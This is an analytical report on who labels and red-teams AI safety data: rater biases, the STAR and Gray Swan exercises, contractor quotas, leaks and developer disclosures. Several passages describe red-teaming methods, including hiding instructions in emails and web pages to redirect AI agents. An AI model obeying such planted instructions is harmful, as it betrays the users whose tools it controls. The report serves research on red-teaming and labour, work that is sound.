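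Left-leaning workers matched the experts' labels 70% of the time, compared with 63% for right-leaning workers and 58% for those in the centre. Left-leaning workers labelled 29% of tweets as hate speech, and right-leaning workers labelled 42%. Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women need men's protection, tended to label more tweets as hateful and to match the experts less often.

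These figures don't show that left-leaning workers were better at recognising hate. The experts classed 90 of the 140 tweets as harmless, so someone who labelled every tweet harmless would have been right 64% of the time, more often than the average right-leaning worker. Anyone who labelled too many tweets hateful, whether from conviction or inattention, would look inaccurate. Inattentive people may also give middling answers to questionnaires, which could produce some of the correlations with personality and beliefs.

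In a 2022 study by Sap and others, summarised by Hettiachchi and colleagues, conservative raters and those with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. A classifier trained on their labels could therefore allow insults aimed at Black people while blocking ordinary posts written by them.

The effect of workers' beliefs on their ratings probably depends on the instructions and the threat of lost pay. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine workers, most of whom put the task's instructions before their own opinions because a client could refuse to pay for work that looked subjective. One worker relied on his own view more freely because he had built up some standing on the platform. A developer who recruits a varied group of raters might therefore lose much of that variety by penalising unusual answers.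 Röttger and colleagues' experiment also suggests that instructions matter, since detailed rules removed most of the disagreement between raters.

### From stereotypes to classifiers

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) looked for stereotypes in people's labels and then in a trained classifier. The researchers first asked 857 American adults how friendly, helpful, violent and intelligent they considered a typical member of eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims and liberals. The same people then labelled 56 posts about those groups. People labelled more posts as hateful when they thought the group was more intelligent, by about 3% for each point on an eight-point scale, which would mean about 23% more hate labels from one end of the scale to the other. They also disagreed less with other raters about groups they thought were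 more intelligent. How warm they thought a group was made no clear difference.

The researchers also examined 27,665 posts that 18 trained assistants had labelled. They had no record of the assistants' beliefs, so they measured stereotypes by how closely each group's name was associated with words for competence and warmth in a large collection of text. The assistants disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups whose names were weakly associated with these words. Unlike the untrained raters, they also gave more hate labels to posts about groups that the text associated with less competence, possibly because those groups do attract more hate.

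The team trained a classifier on these labels 100 times, each time testing it on posts left out of training. It wrongly flagged harmless posts and missed hateful ones more often when the posts were about groups with weaker associations, so its errors followed stereotypes in the language.

The study does not establish that the classifier learned stereotypes from the raters who labelled the posts. The researchers defined an error as a departure from the raters' majority label, so a classifier that perfectly copied the raters' prejudices would have made no errors. The stereotypes could also have come from BERT, the model the classifier started from, which had already learned associations from large amounts of text. Raters' disagreement about certain groups may also have left the classifier with noisier examples. To separate these explanations, researchers could train the same model on labels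 from people with different measured beliefs and compare its answers.

### Reasons in raters' own words

The 637 people who rated the Adversarial Nibbler images could also explain their scores in comments, and they left 5,372 of them. *Just a Strange Pic*, by Wang, Díaz and colleagues, analyses these comments for reasons that the rating form missed. The form's only options for the kind of harm were bias, sexually explicit content and violence.

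Many raters reacted to flaws that developers would normally treat as image-quality problems. They called distorted faces disturbing, and one thought a distortion meant that the person was in pain. Others had been told to focus on the image but judged the prompt as well, and remarked that a racist prompt had produced a harmless image. Some commented on nudity and ignored a stereotype in the same image. Two raters who gave the same score could therefore have been judging different things.

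The comments don't represent all the raters equally. A third of the raters left none, while 90 left more than 20 each. Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to detect moral reasoning in the comments. In a test on posts labelled by people, it missed more than half of the examples of every moral theme, so their own reading of the comments is better evidence than their counts of moral themes.

On a scale from 0 to 4, women rated the harm to themselves at 0.98 on average and men at 0.77, but their ratings of harm to others were much closer, at 1.21 and 1.13. Black raters saw less difference between harm to themselves and harm to others than White raters did. A vendor that asks raters "is this harmful?" without saying to whom may therefore get a larger gap between groups than one that asks about harm to other people.

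The researchers tested whether women gave higher scores because many of the images showed women in sexual or stereotyped ways. When they removed 350 sexual and gender-related images, the difference between men and women in how they rated the two kinds of harm hardly changed. Removing 200 images about race and nationality also made little difference to the comparison between White and non-White raters. The depiction of raters' own identity is therefore not the main reason these groups differ. A developer that consults women only about images of women would miss most of the difference between women's and men's ratings.

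### Matching people to the harm

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) designed the red-teaming exercise in *STAR* around differences between people. They collected 8,360 conversations with an unnamed chatbot in January 2024. They paid red-teamers for time spent and let them opt out of tasks.

Software generated a separate assignment for each conversation from up to five parameters. Each assignment specified a rule to make the chatbot break, how aggressively to attack, and a purpose to imitate, such as looking for information. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, it also specified a target group by race, gender or both. The red-teamer then chose a topic and could continue for as long as they liked. Conversations averaged about 16 turns, compared with about four in Anthropic's 2022 exercise.

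The researchers compared topic coverage by placing samples from STAR, Anthropic's attacks, the 2023 DEF CON event and conversations flagged by ordinary users on a map of topics. They judged by eye that STAR was comparably broad despite its narrower instructions. However, their counts for 20 topic clusters show that STAR was somewhat less broad than the more open exercises. By the formula used earlier for contributors, the effective number of topics is 7.4 for STAR, 8.3 for Anthropic's data and 10.3 for DEF CON. About 42% of STAR's conversations fell into two clusters, one on racism and one on race and gender bias, which were the topics its assignments asked for.

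The parameters did more to direct attacks than to make them more varied. They spread attacks fairly evenly across races and genders, so the researchers could see that the chatbot's failures depended on combinations of the two, which separate tests of race and gender would have missed. The four sources also differed in their people, models and dates, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the instructions.

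STAR sent medical conversations to medical professionals and public-interest topics to fact-checkers. Where possible, it sent attacks on a demographic group to raters from that group. These in-group raters said the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 38–39% for other raters according to the paper's tables (the text gives 30%). The difference was clear for hate speech (50% against about 40%) but not for stereotypes (44% against 41%). In-group raters were more likely to object to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Other raters gave more credit for disclaimers and more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudice.

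Some of the gap may come from the instructions. STAR told matched raters that they were best suited to judge from the perspective of their group, which could encourage them to look harder for offence. The analysis also compared overall percentages, not the judgements of an insider and an outsider on the same conversation. A cleaner test would give both kinds of rater the same conversations and instructions.

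Matching also limited coverage. The researchers couldn't recruit enough non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men, so STAR has fewer attacks on those groups. A developer that requires matched raters may collect the least data about the groups that are hardest to recruit.

Two raters judged each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their answers. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave another rating. These arbitrators usually found merit in both sides. Their explanations also exposed gaps in the rules, such as whether a fictional story containing a stereotype promotes it. Knowing about these gaps helps in revising the instructions, but Weidinger and colleagues did not measure whether arbitration made the labels more accurate or consistent. A persuasive explanation from a rater could also influence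 the arbitrator.

### How much demographics explain

Demographics may be a poor guide to how an individual will rate. Movva and colleagues calculated how closely each DICES rater's answers followed GPT-4's. The standard deviation was 0.107 among all raters and between 0.075 and 0.132 within race and gender groups, so some groups varied more than the whole pool. If race and gender explained the differences, raters within a group would have varied less. An older comparison across 50 countries, which Hettiachchi and colleagues summarise, also found larger differences between individuals than between countries in ratings of how hateful comments were.

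The model by Homan and colleagues seems to support this view, but demographics could account for more of the variation in ratings than it suggests. Without demographic information, the model explained 58.8% of the variation. Adding demographics and the round of data collection raised this by 1.6 points, to 60.4%. However, the first version already gave each rater a personal level of strictness. If all the Black raters had been equally strict, their personal levels would have captured that, leaving nothing for race to add. When the model left out the personal levels, demographics and the collection round explained about 28%, but much of that may come from the rounds. Neither the 1.6 points nor the 28% therefore shows how much demographics explain.

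Differences between groups of raters are harder to detect when the groups are small. Movva and colleagues found no group whose agreement with GPT-4 differed clearly from that of a random group of the same size, but they note that the DICES dataset is too small to rule out a meaningful difference. Vendors with five raters per item could not detect one. Larger groups would help, as would statistical models that give less weight to extreme results from small groups.

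Demographics can have a weak average effect on ratings and still make a large difference on particular items. Most conversations have nothing to do with lynching, for example, so averaging over all of them dilutes a difference that could be decisive for the few that do. Recruiting a varied pool is therefore worthwhile even if demographics predict most ratings badly. It is also worth looking at the individual items where groups disagree before combining their votes, because the pooled label depends on how many people from each group the vendor hired.

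Matching can also treat one person as the spokesman for a whole group. In DICES, Black raters agreed with each other only slightly more (0.193) than with everyone else (0.181), so one Black rater's answer was hardly a better guide to another's than an outsider's was. STAR normally used two raters per conversation, and at most three, and asked them to judge from their group's perspective. A Black woman could reasonably be unsure whether to give her own opinion or to guess what others in her group think.

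Weidinger and colleagues defend matching partly on moral grounds. They argue that people targeted by hate speech have a more legitimate claim to judge it, as well as relevant experience. This argument doesn't require everyone in a group to agree, but it gives developers a reason to ask several members and keep their disagreements. Developers could also ask each person for their own view, so that nobody has to speak for the group.

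Matched raters' expertise exposes them to distressing content. The method assigns racist conversations to members of the groups they insult, and women in other projects have reportedly been assigned sexual content. A developer could reduce this burden by sending matched raters only the items that other raters disagree about, but it would then miss items that those raters all consider harmless and matched raters would not.

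### Who writes the attacks

All of these studies compare raters, but only STAR also compares the people who wrote the attacks. Anthropic couldn't compare its red-teamers in 2022 because its survey of them was anonymous. More evidence about attack writers would be useful, since even a perfectly balanced group of raters can't judge attacks that nobody wrote.

Weidinger and colleagues expected people to know the stereotypes about their own group better than outsiders and to write more realistic attacks on it. They planned for members of the target group to write half the attacks and outsiders the other half. Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders in 29%. Members got it to break at least one rule, assigned or not, in 41% and outsiders in 35%. Neither difference was statistically clear.

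These results show only how often attacks succeeded, so they leave the original idea mostly untested. Two red-teamers could succeed equally often even if one used a familiar slur and the other an allusion that only insiders recognise. To detect such differences, researchers would have to compare the variety of each group's attacks and ask people who know the subject how realistic the attacks are.

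The languages red-teamers speak may matter more than their race or gender. Everyone in STAR lived in the United States and attacked the chatbot in English, as in most red-teaming. A red-teamer who speaks only English can't write an attack in Yoruba or Tagalog, however well her instructions describe the harm.

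## Interviews, surveys and leaked documents from contractors

Researchers designed most of the exercises described so far and published the results. Commercial vendors rarely let outsiders watch, so most of what is known about work inside them comes from workers who talked to academics, unions or journalists, or leaked documents. These sources describe situations that no experiment has reproduced, such as a manager ending a test because the attacks were succeeding. But they almost never include the prompts or labels that the workers produced, so readers usually have to infer the effect on the data.

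One of the three largest studies is *Organization Matters*, for which Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work, including company employees, outside contractors and university researchers. They found the first few through sites such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked those people to suggest others. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience.

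For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people in the summer of 2023 and interviewed 22, recruiting through technology companies and their vendors. Participants moderated posts, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and many did more than one of these jobs. Nine of the 67 did some red-teaming, but only four of those nine did it exclusively.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, is based on 160 survey responses and 15 interviews, collected in the United States between April and July 2025. Many of the workers rated search results or chatbot answers, and few described red-teaming. The union represents workers at Google's parent company and its contractors. The two groups tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. The Alphabet Workers Union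 (2025) presented the results as a concern for policymakers, so it had an interest in what the survey found.

### Keyword lists and ready-made prompts

Ren and colleagues interviewed a man who worked for a social media platform, on a model that writes comments under users' posts. His team of four received a list of keywords, and each person watched for a different part of the list. They met to divide up the work but had no broader goal to discuss. Another interviewee, an outside expert who tested a government chatbot, received four or five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them.

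A list like this defines harm as the appearance of a listed word. That makes labelling easy and consistent, but a forged sick note contains no sensitive terms, so a chatbot could write one and still pass. If red-teamers write every prompt to draw out a listed word, the dataset will cover little else. Ren and colleagues warn of the same "tunnel vision", though they did not examine any prompts. The lists are also meant to satisfy Chinese rules about online content, so the practice may be less common elsewhere.

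The expert's manager also told the red-teamers to use their imaginations, because the engineers would already have fixed any attack described online. This might produce more varied prompts, but it leaves old attacks untested on the assumption that they no longer work.

Two red-teamers in *AURA* sent prepared lists of prompts to a model and judged its answers. One found it reassuring not to have invented the prompts. A list can therefore spare people some of the strain of playing the attacker. But red-teamers who only run a list add no attacks to it, so attacks missing from the list are also missing from the data, however many people work through it.

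A contractor in China said he needed large amounts of misinformation to test a model, but convincing fakes were scarce. He had ChatGPT write many versions of each one, and the rest of his team adopted the method. If they turned 10 stories into 100 versions each, they would have had 1,000 items but effectively only 10 stories. This may suit a test of whether volume alone can mislead a model, but as training data it would mostly teach the model to recognise those 10 stories.

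### Attacks that managers stopped

The same contractor said that on the fifth day of one test, his boss hinted that the defenders should win because that would avoid trouble later. Another contractor described a test of weather software in which his team first produced false disaster warnings, which managers found entertaining enough to use in promotion. When the team then got into the system behind the software and paused its sensors, the managers angrily ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders could not fix the weakness because it came from the design of the whole system.

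Pausing the sensors was an ordinary computer intrusion, which differs from prompting a model to produce harmful output. But managers could have the same motive to end a test in either case, since the most serious failures are often the most expensive to fix. If they end tests when such failures appear, the remaining data will over-represent attacks the company can easily handle, and the attack success rate will look better.

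Ren and colleagues present the two contractors as separate examples, but they may have worked on the same project. Both talked about false weather warnings and said their superiors wanted the defenders to win. One belonged to a red team of six, and the other described a project with six junior red-teamers and seventeen senior engineers defending. Since participants recommended each other, two colleagues could easily have ended up in the sample.

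Other interviewees described milder pressure. Eleven said that red-teaming began only after the software was built, and four said it happened just before release, when any serious finding could delay the launch. A woman who tested a virtual make-up and clothing app mentioned a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company did not want to be the least compliant firm in AI safety but would settle for second least, because regulators were then unlikely to single it out. A company with that attitude has little reason to keep looking for failures once its product passes the required checks.

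### Deadlines and unpaid hours

In the American survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of this group, or at least a third of everyone surveyed, thought the time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% had skipped tasks or passed them to someone else for this reason, and a third did so frequently every week.

The skipping is the survey's most direct evidence that deadlines change the data. Workers short of time probably skip the longest and most complicated items. If the next worker has the same deadline, those items may never get a label, or may get one from somebody who didn't read them properly. The survey did not track what happened to the skipped tasks.

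Several respondents rated material for Google through vendors. One, who worked for Telus, checked whether YouTube videos broke the rules. He said he might have five minutes for a three-hour video, and would be paid for only five if he took ten. Five minutes is less than 3% of such a video, so he could easily miss a violation, and his mistakes would tend to be harmful videos rated "harmless". A worker at another vendor recalled the man in charge of all Google rating projects warning her team that they would lose their jobs if they didn't work faster. These are individual accounts, and the survey includes no error rates for rushed ratings.

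Only one account from the survey concerns deadlines in red-teaming. A former worker on the platform Outlier had two hours to make a model "break", and earned nothing if the time ran out first. This is payment per success with an added risk of losing two hours' work. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a familiar attack took four minutes and worked half the time, while a novel one took 15 minutes and worked one time in five. A red-teamer who used the familiar attack could try 30 times in two hours and would almost certainly be paid. With the novel attack, she could try eight times, and her chance of earning nothing would be

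$$0.8^8 \approx 0.17$$

or about one in six. Somebody who depends on the money would have good reason to stay with the familiar attack. The Outlier worker described the pressure but did not say what kinds of attack people wrote under it.

The best-known dispute over quotas involves labelling, not red-teaming. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, a vendor with staff in Kenya, to label as training data for a filter that detects toxic text. About three dozen workers, in three teams, labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo (2023) interviewed four of them for the TIME magazine article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* and read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips.

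Three of the workers told Perrigo they had to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the requirement was 70. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

Without any breaks, the workers' figure of 150 to 250 passages would leave between 2.2 and 3.6 minutes for each, and Sama's figure of 70 would leave 7.7 minutes. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Reading 1,000 words at 250 words a minute takes four minutes, so at the workers' pace, anyone who read a long passage to the end would fall behind and have to make up the time on shorter ones. Sama's pace would leave time to read it and think about the label. The disagreement therefore matters for the quality of the data as well as for the workers, but Perrigo's article does not report how accurate the labels were at either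 pace.

Pay also depended on speed. Perrigo reported that the most junior workers took home between $1.32 an hour and $1.44 if they exceeded all their targets, including accuracy and speed. Sama said pay on the project ranged from $1.46 to $3.74 an hour but declined to say which jobs paid the most. Workers also earned commission for accuracy, so they could not simply guess as fast as possible. How much the accuracy target offset the speed target would depend on how many labels senior staff checked.

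Better-paid employees also complained about targets. Many in *AURA* said that managers judged their productivity by hours worked or the amount of content reviewed, which pushed them to work long hours. One had to keep viewing content even on days when there wasn't enough of it. These employees would have preferred a measure that also accounted for the severity of the material. A simple count makes time spent on one difficult case look unproductive. A red-teamer in the study said that her team had so many new features to test that its schedule was always overbooked, but she did not mention a quota of attacks.

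### Unclear rules

In the American survey, only 14% of respondents said the standards they had to meet were completely clear. Half found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. 83% said that at least once a month they were given tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. The report's summary gives 87%, apparently by counting everyone who didn't answer "never". One fact-checker described instructions that changed three or four times in quick succession and guessed that bad instructions caused 75% of poor work. Repeated revisions would leave a dataset with labels made under several versions of the rules.

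AWU-CWA and TechEquity also describe a change in the rules for rating Google's Gemini models. Raters without the "critical expertise" for a specialised answer used to pass it to someone else. In late 2024, Google began telling them to rate the parts they understood. This could be worse for a safety label than leaving the item blank. A rater who can judge the tone of an answer about medicines but not the dose might approve a polite but dangerous response, and the label would look the same as an expert's.

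Perrigo found a more specific gap in the documents from Kenya. A labeller asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label a sexual story as sexual violence when it was unclear whether one character consented. The document contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. The filter would have learned from whichever label she chose in the same way as from labels that followed a rule.

In a separate pilot project, Sama collected 1,400 images for OpenAI and placed some of them in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had sent additional instructions mentioning illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication and said that it had never wanted images in that category and had not opened the material. Sama ended all its work for OpenAI soon afterwards. In both companies' accounts, a misunderstanding or a late change in the instructions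 had serious consequences before anyone corrected it.

More recent leaks mostly concern general response rating, in which contractors judge how good an answer is. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology site 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wants, and rate several responses for accuracy, warmth and style. They also look for sycophancy. OpenAI told 404 Media that it uses a model to remove personal information from the conversations, and acknowledged that some of it can get through.

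These contractors have instructions to escalate any task with "potential safety concerns". Someone else presumably handles the obvious safety cases, so the contractors' working conditions are weak evidence about safety labels. But general raters still have to notice a problem before they can escalate it. If they miss one, a harmful answer stays among the ordinary tasks, and raters can prefer it for its style.

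Microsoft's image reviewers rate the quality of edits, including on requests that raise obvious questions of harm. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) reports that at least hundreds of contractors review pictures that users have asked the Copilot chatbot to edit. A contractor sees the original picture, the request and two edited versions, and picks the better edit. Many of the requests are sexual, and one worker called them "dubiously consensual".

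Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026) summarises the criteria as whether the edit follows the request, leaves the rest of the picture alone, avoids visible flaws and looks good overall. None of these criteria addresses harm. The leaked instructions also encourage contractors to trust their intuition and, if in doubt, go with their first impression. First impressions are useful for spotting a badly drawn hand, but they are a poor guide to whether the woman in a photograph agreed to the edit.

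If a user asks Copilot to sexualise a stranger's photograph, a contractor who follows the criteria will choose the edit that does it more convincingly. If Microsoft then trained a model on that choice, the model would learn to do it better, even if the contractor was appalled. Cox quotes one contractor who complained about having to focus on which model had produced the "appropriate bust size". It is unknown whether Microsoft removes such items before training or has other staff label them for harm. In its reply, also quoted by Bot Mutiny, the company said only that it uses customer data as described in its terms of use, including to improve products and enforce its code of conduct.

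### Chatbot answers and deliberate mistakes

Some raters use AI to make the judgements they are paid to make themselves. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for using AI. A contractor who admitted using AI shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the contractors worked through the vendor Mercor, which said that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

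Other contractors check the work for signs of AI. Their instructions forbid automated detection tools as unreliable and advise them to judge the overall pattern. They look for signs such as repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very quick work. Honest workers who hurry to meet time targets may therefore come under suspicion. Reviewers may also mistake a person's natural style for a chatbot's, and if people with that style lose their jobs, the dataset loses their judgements.

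One contractor told Cox that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught using AI. This does not give a rate, and dismissals would count only the people reviewers detected. The measured rates of AI use among crowdworkers come from other platforms and tasks, so they can't show how common it was in this group. Cox also did not report any AI-written red-team attacks. The contractors were working to improve ChatGPT's answers in general.

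A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, said he either chose responses at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. He doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

For a preference model that learns from many judgements of similar responses, the contractor is probably right. Suppose honest raters prefer one response 70% of the time. If a saboteur makes a share *w* of all judgements and always picks the worse response, the better one will win only 0.7 × (1 − *w*) of comparisons. A saboteur who does 1% of the work would lower its share from 70% to 69.3%. But a few people often do most of the work. In the Anthropic project, about 20 people supplied 80% of the data, an average of 4% each, and a saboteur who did that much would lower the share to about 67%. A drop of that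 size would reverse only very close calls. Sabotage could do more harm in training that learns from each recorded choice separately. The contractor's claim is also hard to check, since someone who wants to damage a model may exaggerate the damage he has done.

### Who gets the worst material

A red-teamer at an online shopping company told Ren and colleagues that her team was mostly male when she joined, but that managers gradually gave the work of testing AI-generated pornography to women. Some of the men had said the material affected their lives, including their sex lives, and the managers apparently considered women more stable and less likely to quit. Ren and colleagues draw a general conclusion about gender and red-teaming, but only this woman described the change, and only two of their 17 interviewees were women.

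The change could also have affected the labels. In the earlier comparison of people rating unsafe images, a randomly chosen woman had a 55% chance of giving a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man. If the same difference applied here and the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flagged 20% of images using men's scores would flag about 25% using women's. A developer who tracked harm rates might then think the model had got worse. But the direction of the effect is far from certain, because managers chose women who seemed able to tolerate the material, and these women might have flagged less than other women.

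Workers often have a formal right to refuse disturbing material. In the American survey, 70% of respondents had received a consent form for sensitive content, and most said they could opt out or move to another project. Another 11% said they would be fired if they didn't sign. A Telus worker who had seen videos of people dying thought opting out might leave no tasks to do. When refusing means losing income, the people who label the worst material will tend to be those who most need the money, whether or not they are the best at judging such material.

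One interviewee in *AURA* thought that becoming "hardened" to harmful content could cloud a person's judgement, while another felt that exposure had left them both hardened and oversensitive. These are rare first-hand reports of a possible effect on decisions, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare anyone's labels over time. Like the clinical evidence, the reports leave the direction of the effect uncertain.

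Access to psychological support differed widely across the three studies. Everyone who answered the *AURA* survey had access to professional help, and 72% had used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. In the American survey, 62% said their employer offered no mental health support. Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' study had no formal support either, and one red-teamer said that staff had to take responsibility for their own mental health. The four Sama workers were entitled to counselling, but told Perrigo that sessions were unhelpful and that pressure to be productive made them rare. Sama replied that individual and group sessions with licensed therapists were available at any time.

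These figures don't have to conflict. *AURA* recruited through companies willing to help with a study of workers' wellbeing, and nearly all of its respondents had full-time jobs. Companies that offer no support would be less likely to take part. Even so, one interviewee said wellbeing sessions were "not for vendors".

### People who can't talk, and numbers that nobody has

Recruiting through companies probably makes conditions look better than they are, and recruiting through a union's networks probably makes them look worse. Like surveys of moderators, both methods also miss many people who have left. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may over-represent people who persevered.

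Pay also varies widely. Respondents to the American survey earned a median of $15 an hour, while Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes lawyers, programmers and other specialists who earn $150 or more for training models through brokers such as Mercor and Surge. A developer might use the specialists to red-team dangerous subjects and the cheaper raters for everything else, or divide the work differently. Without knowing which, we cannot tell how much safety data comes from people working under the conditions that the survey describes.

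Secrecy agreements make this harder to investigate. Cox gave his sources anonymity because they were not allowed to speak to the press. Contented workers have little reason to risk breaking these agreements, so leaks probably over-represent angry ones. Frightened workers may also keep quiet, including some with the most to report. Zhang and colleagues did not record participants' employers, to encourage people to take part. This was reasonable, but it means ten similar complaints could come from ten companies or from one badly run team.

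Most of the evidence also doesn't show how common the problems are. The American respondents worked for 28 vendors, an average of fewer than six per vendor, so the survey can't reliably compare one vendor with another. A document Cox saw mentions projects with more than ten thousand contractors, but nobody has published how many of them reviewers dismissed for using AI. The research organisation SOMO linked Google and Microsoft to 15 data vendors each, so a finding about one vendor may apply to only a small part of a developer's data, and perhaps to none of its safety data.

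Courts can sometimes obtain records that workers are forbidden to share. Content moderators have sued their employers over psychological injury, as Gillespie and colleagues note, but a lawyer in such a case would have to prove only that the work caused the injury, not that it changed the labels. A complaint also presents only one side's allegations. The most useful records for studying data would be task logs showing the time spent on each item, the version of the instructions and any later corrections.

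### Accounts that support each other

Several complaints recur across studies and investigations that differ in method, country and participants. Most of the evidence is about rating and labelling rather than red-teaming, so the table separates the two.

| Working condition | Red-teaming | Rating and labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow or incomplete instructions | Keyword lists in China (Ren and colleagues); prepared prompts (Zhang and colleagues) | Unclear standards in the US (AWU-CWA and TechEquity); an unanswered question in Kenya (Perrigo) |
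| Pressure to work quickly | One Outlier worker (AWU-CWA and TechEquity); one overbooked team (Zhang and colleagues) | US survey (AWU-CWA and TechEquity); Kenyan workers, with the quota disputed (Perrigo) |
| Little usable psychological support | Most companies in China (Ren and colleagues) | US survey (AWU-CWA and TechEquity); Kenyan workers, disputed by Sama (Perrigo) |
| Text or answers from a chatbot | One team in China, openly (Ren and colleagues) | OpenAI contractors, against the rules (Cox) |
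| Managers stopping successful attacks | One or two projects in China (Ren and colleagues) | Not applicable |

The evidence is strongest for time pressure on raters. American and Kenyan workers described it independently, three years apart, and the Americans also reported skipping tasks because of it. Sama's lower figure casts doubt on the size of one quota, but not on whether there was a daily requirement. The best-supported finding about red-teamers, reported in two unrelated studies, is that some work from lists other people wrote. The accounts of managers wanting the defenders to win are more alarming, but they come from two contractors who may have been on the same team.

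## What developers and public programmes disclose

Outsiders would depend less on leaks if the organisations that run red-teaming published the working conditions. Since 2024, several have disclosed a fair amount about who took part in their programmes and what participants had to do, but very little about pay and almost nothing about hours.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI recruits outside experts, such as scientists who tested whether its o1 models could plan biological experiments. The instructions testers receive may describe the model and its safeguards, name the priority risks and explain how to record findings. Exploratory projects let testers choose what to test, while more structured ones specify the subject and the kind of attacker to imitate.

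Microsoft relies on an in-house team that had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The team starts from harm that a product could cause in real use and works backwards to the attacks that might cause it.

The nonprofit Humane Intelligence, which helped to organise the 2023 DEF CON event, ran three public exercises in late 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes them. The first, run with the US standards institute NIST, was open online to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers. The second, held in person at the CAMLIS security conference, drew on the 30 highest scorers from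 the first, who attacked office software. The third, run with a Singapore government agency, tested for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

The company Gray Swan runs prize competitions with the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* covers one from spring 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a later one. Competitors attacked *agents*, models that can act through tools such as email or a web browser. In the later competition, they hid their instructions in emails, web pages or other material the agent would read. Gray Swan has kept running such competitions, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bounty with a large prize.

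In the table, "not disclosed" means that the main text of the published account gives no answer. Another document might.

| | OpenAI's outside experts | Microsoft's team | Humane Intelligence, 2024 | Gray Swan, 2025 | Gray Swan, later round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Ahmad and colleagues | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Kennedy and colleagues | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) | Dziemian and colleagues |
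| Who took part | Subject experts, academics, specialist firms | Employees, with subject experts for some topics | 457 enrolled online; finalists from the top 30; participants across nine countries | Almost 2,000 competitors | 464 competitors |
| What they were told | Model, safeguards, priority risks, reporting format | Start from possible real-world harm | Set scenarios; six risk categories in the final | A specific harmful goal in each of 44 scenarios | The exact harmful action, and to conceal it |
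| Hours worked | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; open for a month | Not disclosed; open for about three weeks |
| Pay | Not disclosed; paper urges "fair compensation" | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | $171,800 in prizes | $40,000 in prizes |
| Who judged success | Red-teamers rated risk; staff checked it against policy | Team members, software, subject experts | Not disclosed | AI judges, with appeals to government experts | Software checks and an AI judge |
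| Protection | Paper urges consent and mental health support; provision not disclosed | Ways to disengage; mental health resources | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Use of results | Fixes and automated tests; direct training use not disclosed | Fixes; repeated rounds to make Phi-3 models safer | Singapore results informed new tests; training use not disclosed | A private benchmark; training use not disclosed | A benchmark; data shared with developers for robustness research |

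None of the disclosures says how many hours red-teamers worked, even as an average. Microsoft's figures work out at nearly two operations a month since 2021, but without the size of the team, readers can't tell whether anyone had time to try something new. The prize money is also hard to interpret without hours. In both Gray Swan competitions, the prize pool works out at about $86 per competitor. Competitors made an average of about 900 attempts each in the first and 585 in the second. If each attempt took one minute, they earned an average of about $6 an hour in the first and $9 in the second. Since prizes go to the winners, most people probably earned far less.

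### What prizes pay for

The 2025 competition rewarded people for their total number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a target. A prize for the total works like pay per success, so it makes sense for competitors to reuse familiar attacks. A speed prize also favours attacks they have ready.

A prize for the first person to break a target can reward new ideas, but only if the target is difficult. Suppose the prize is $100 and 100 equally quick competitors know the same familiar attack. If that attack works, someone wins within minutes, and each competitor's expected winnings are $1. If it never works, the prize stays open, and for a competitor who alone has a new attack that succeeds one time in five, the first attempt is worth $20 on average.

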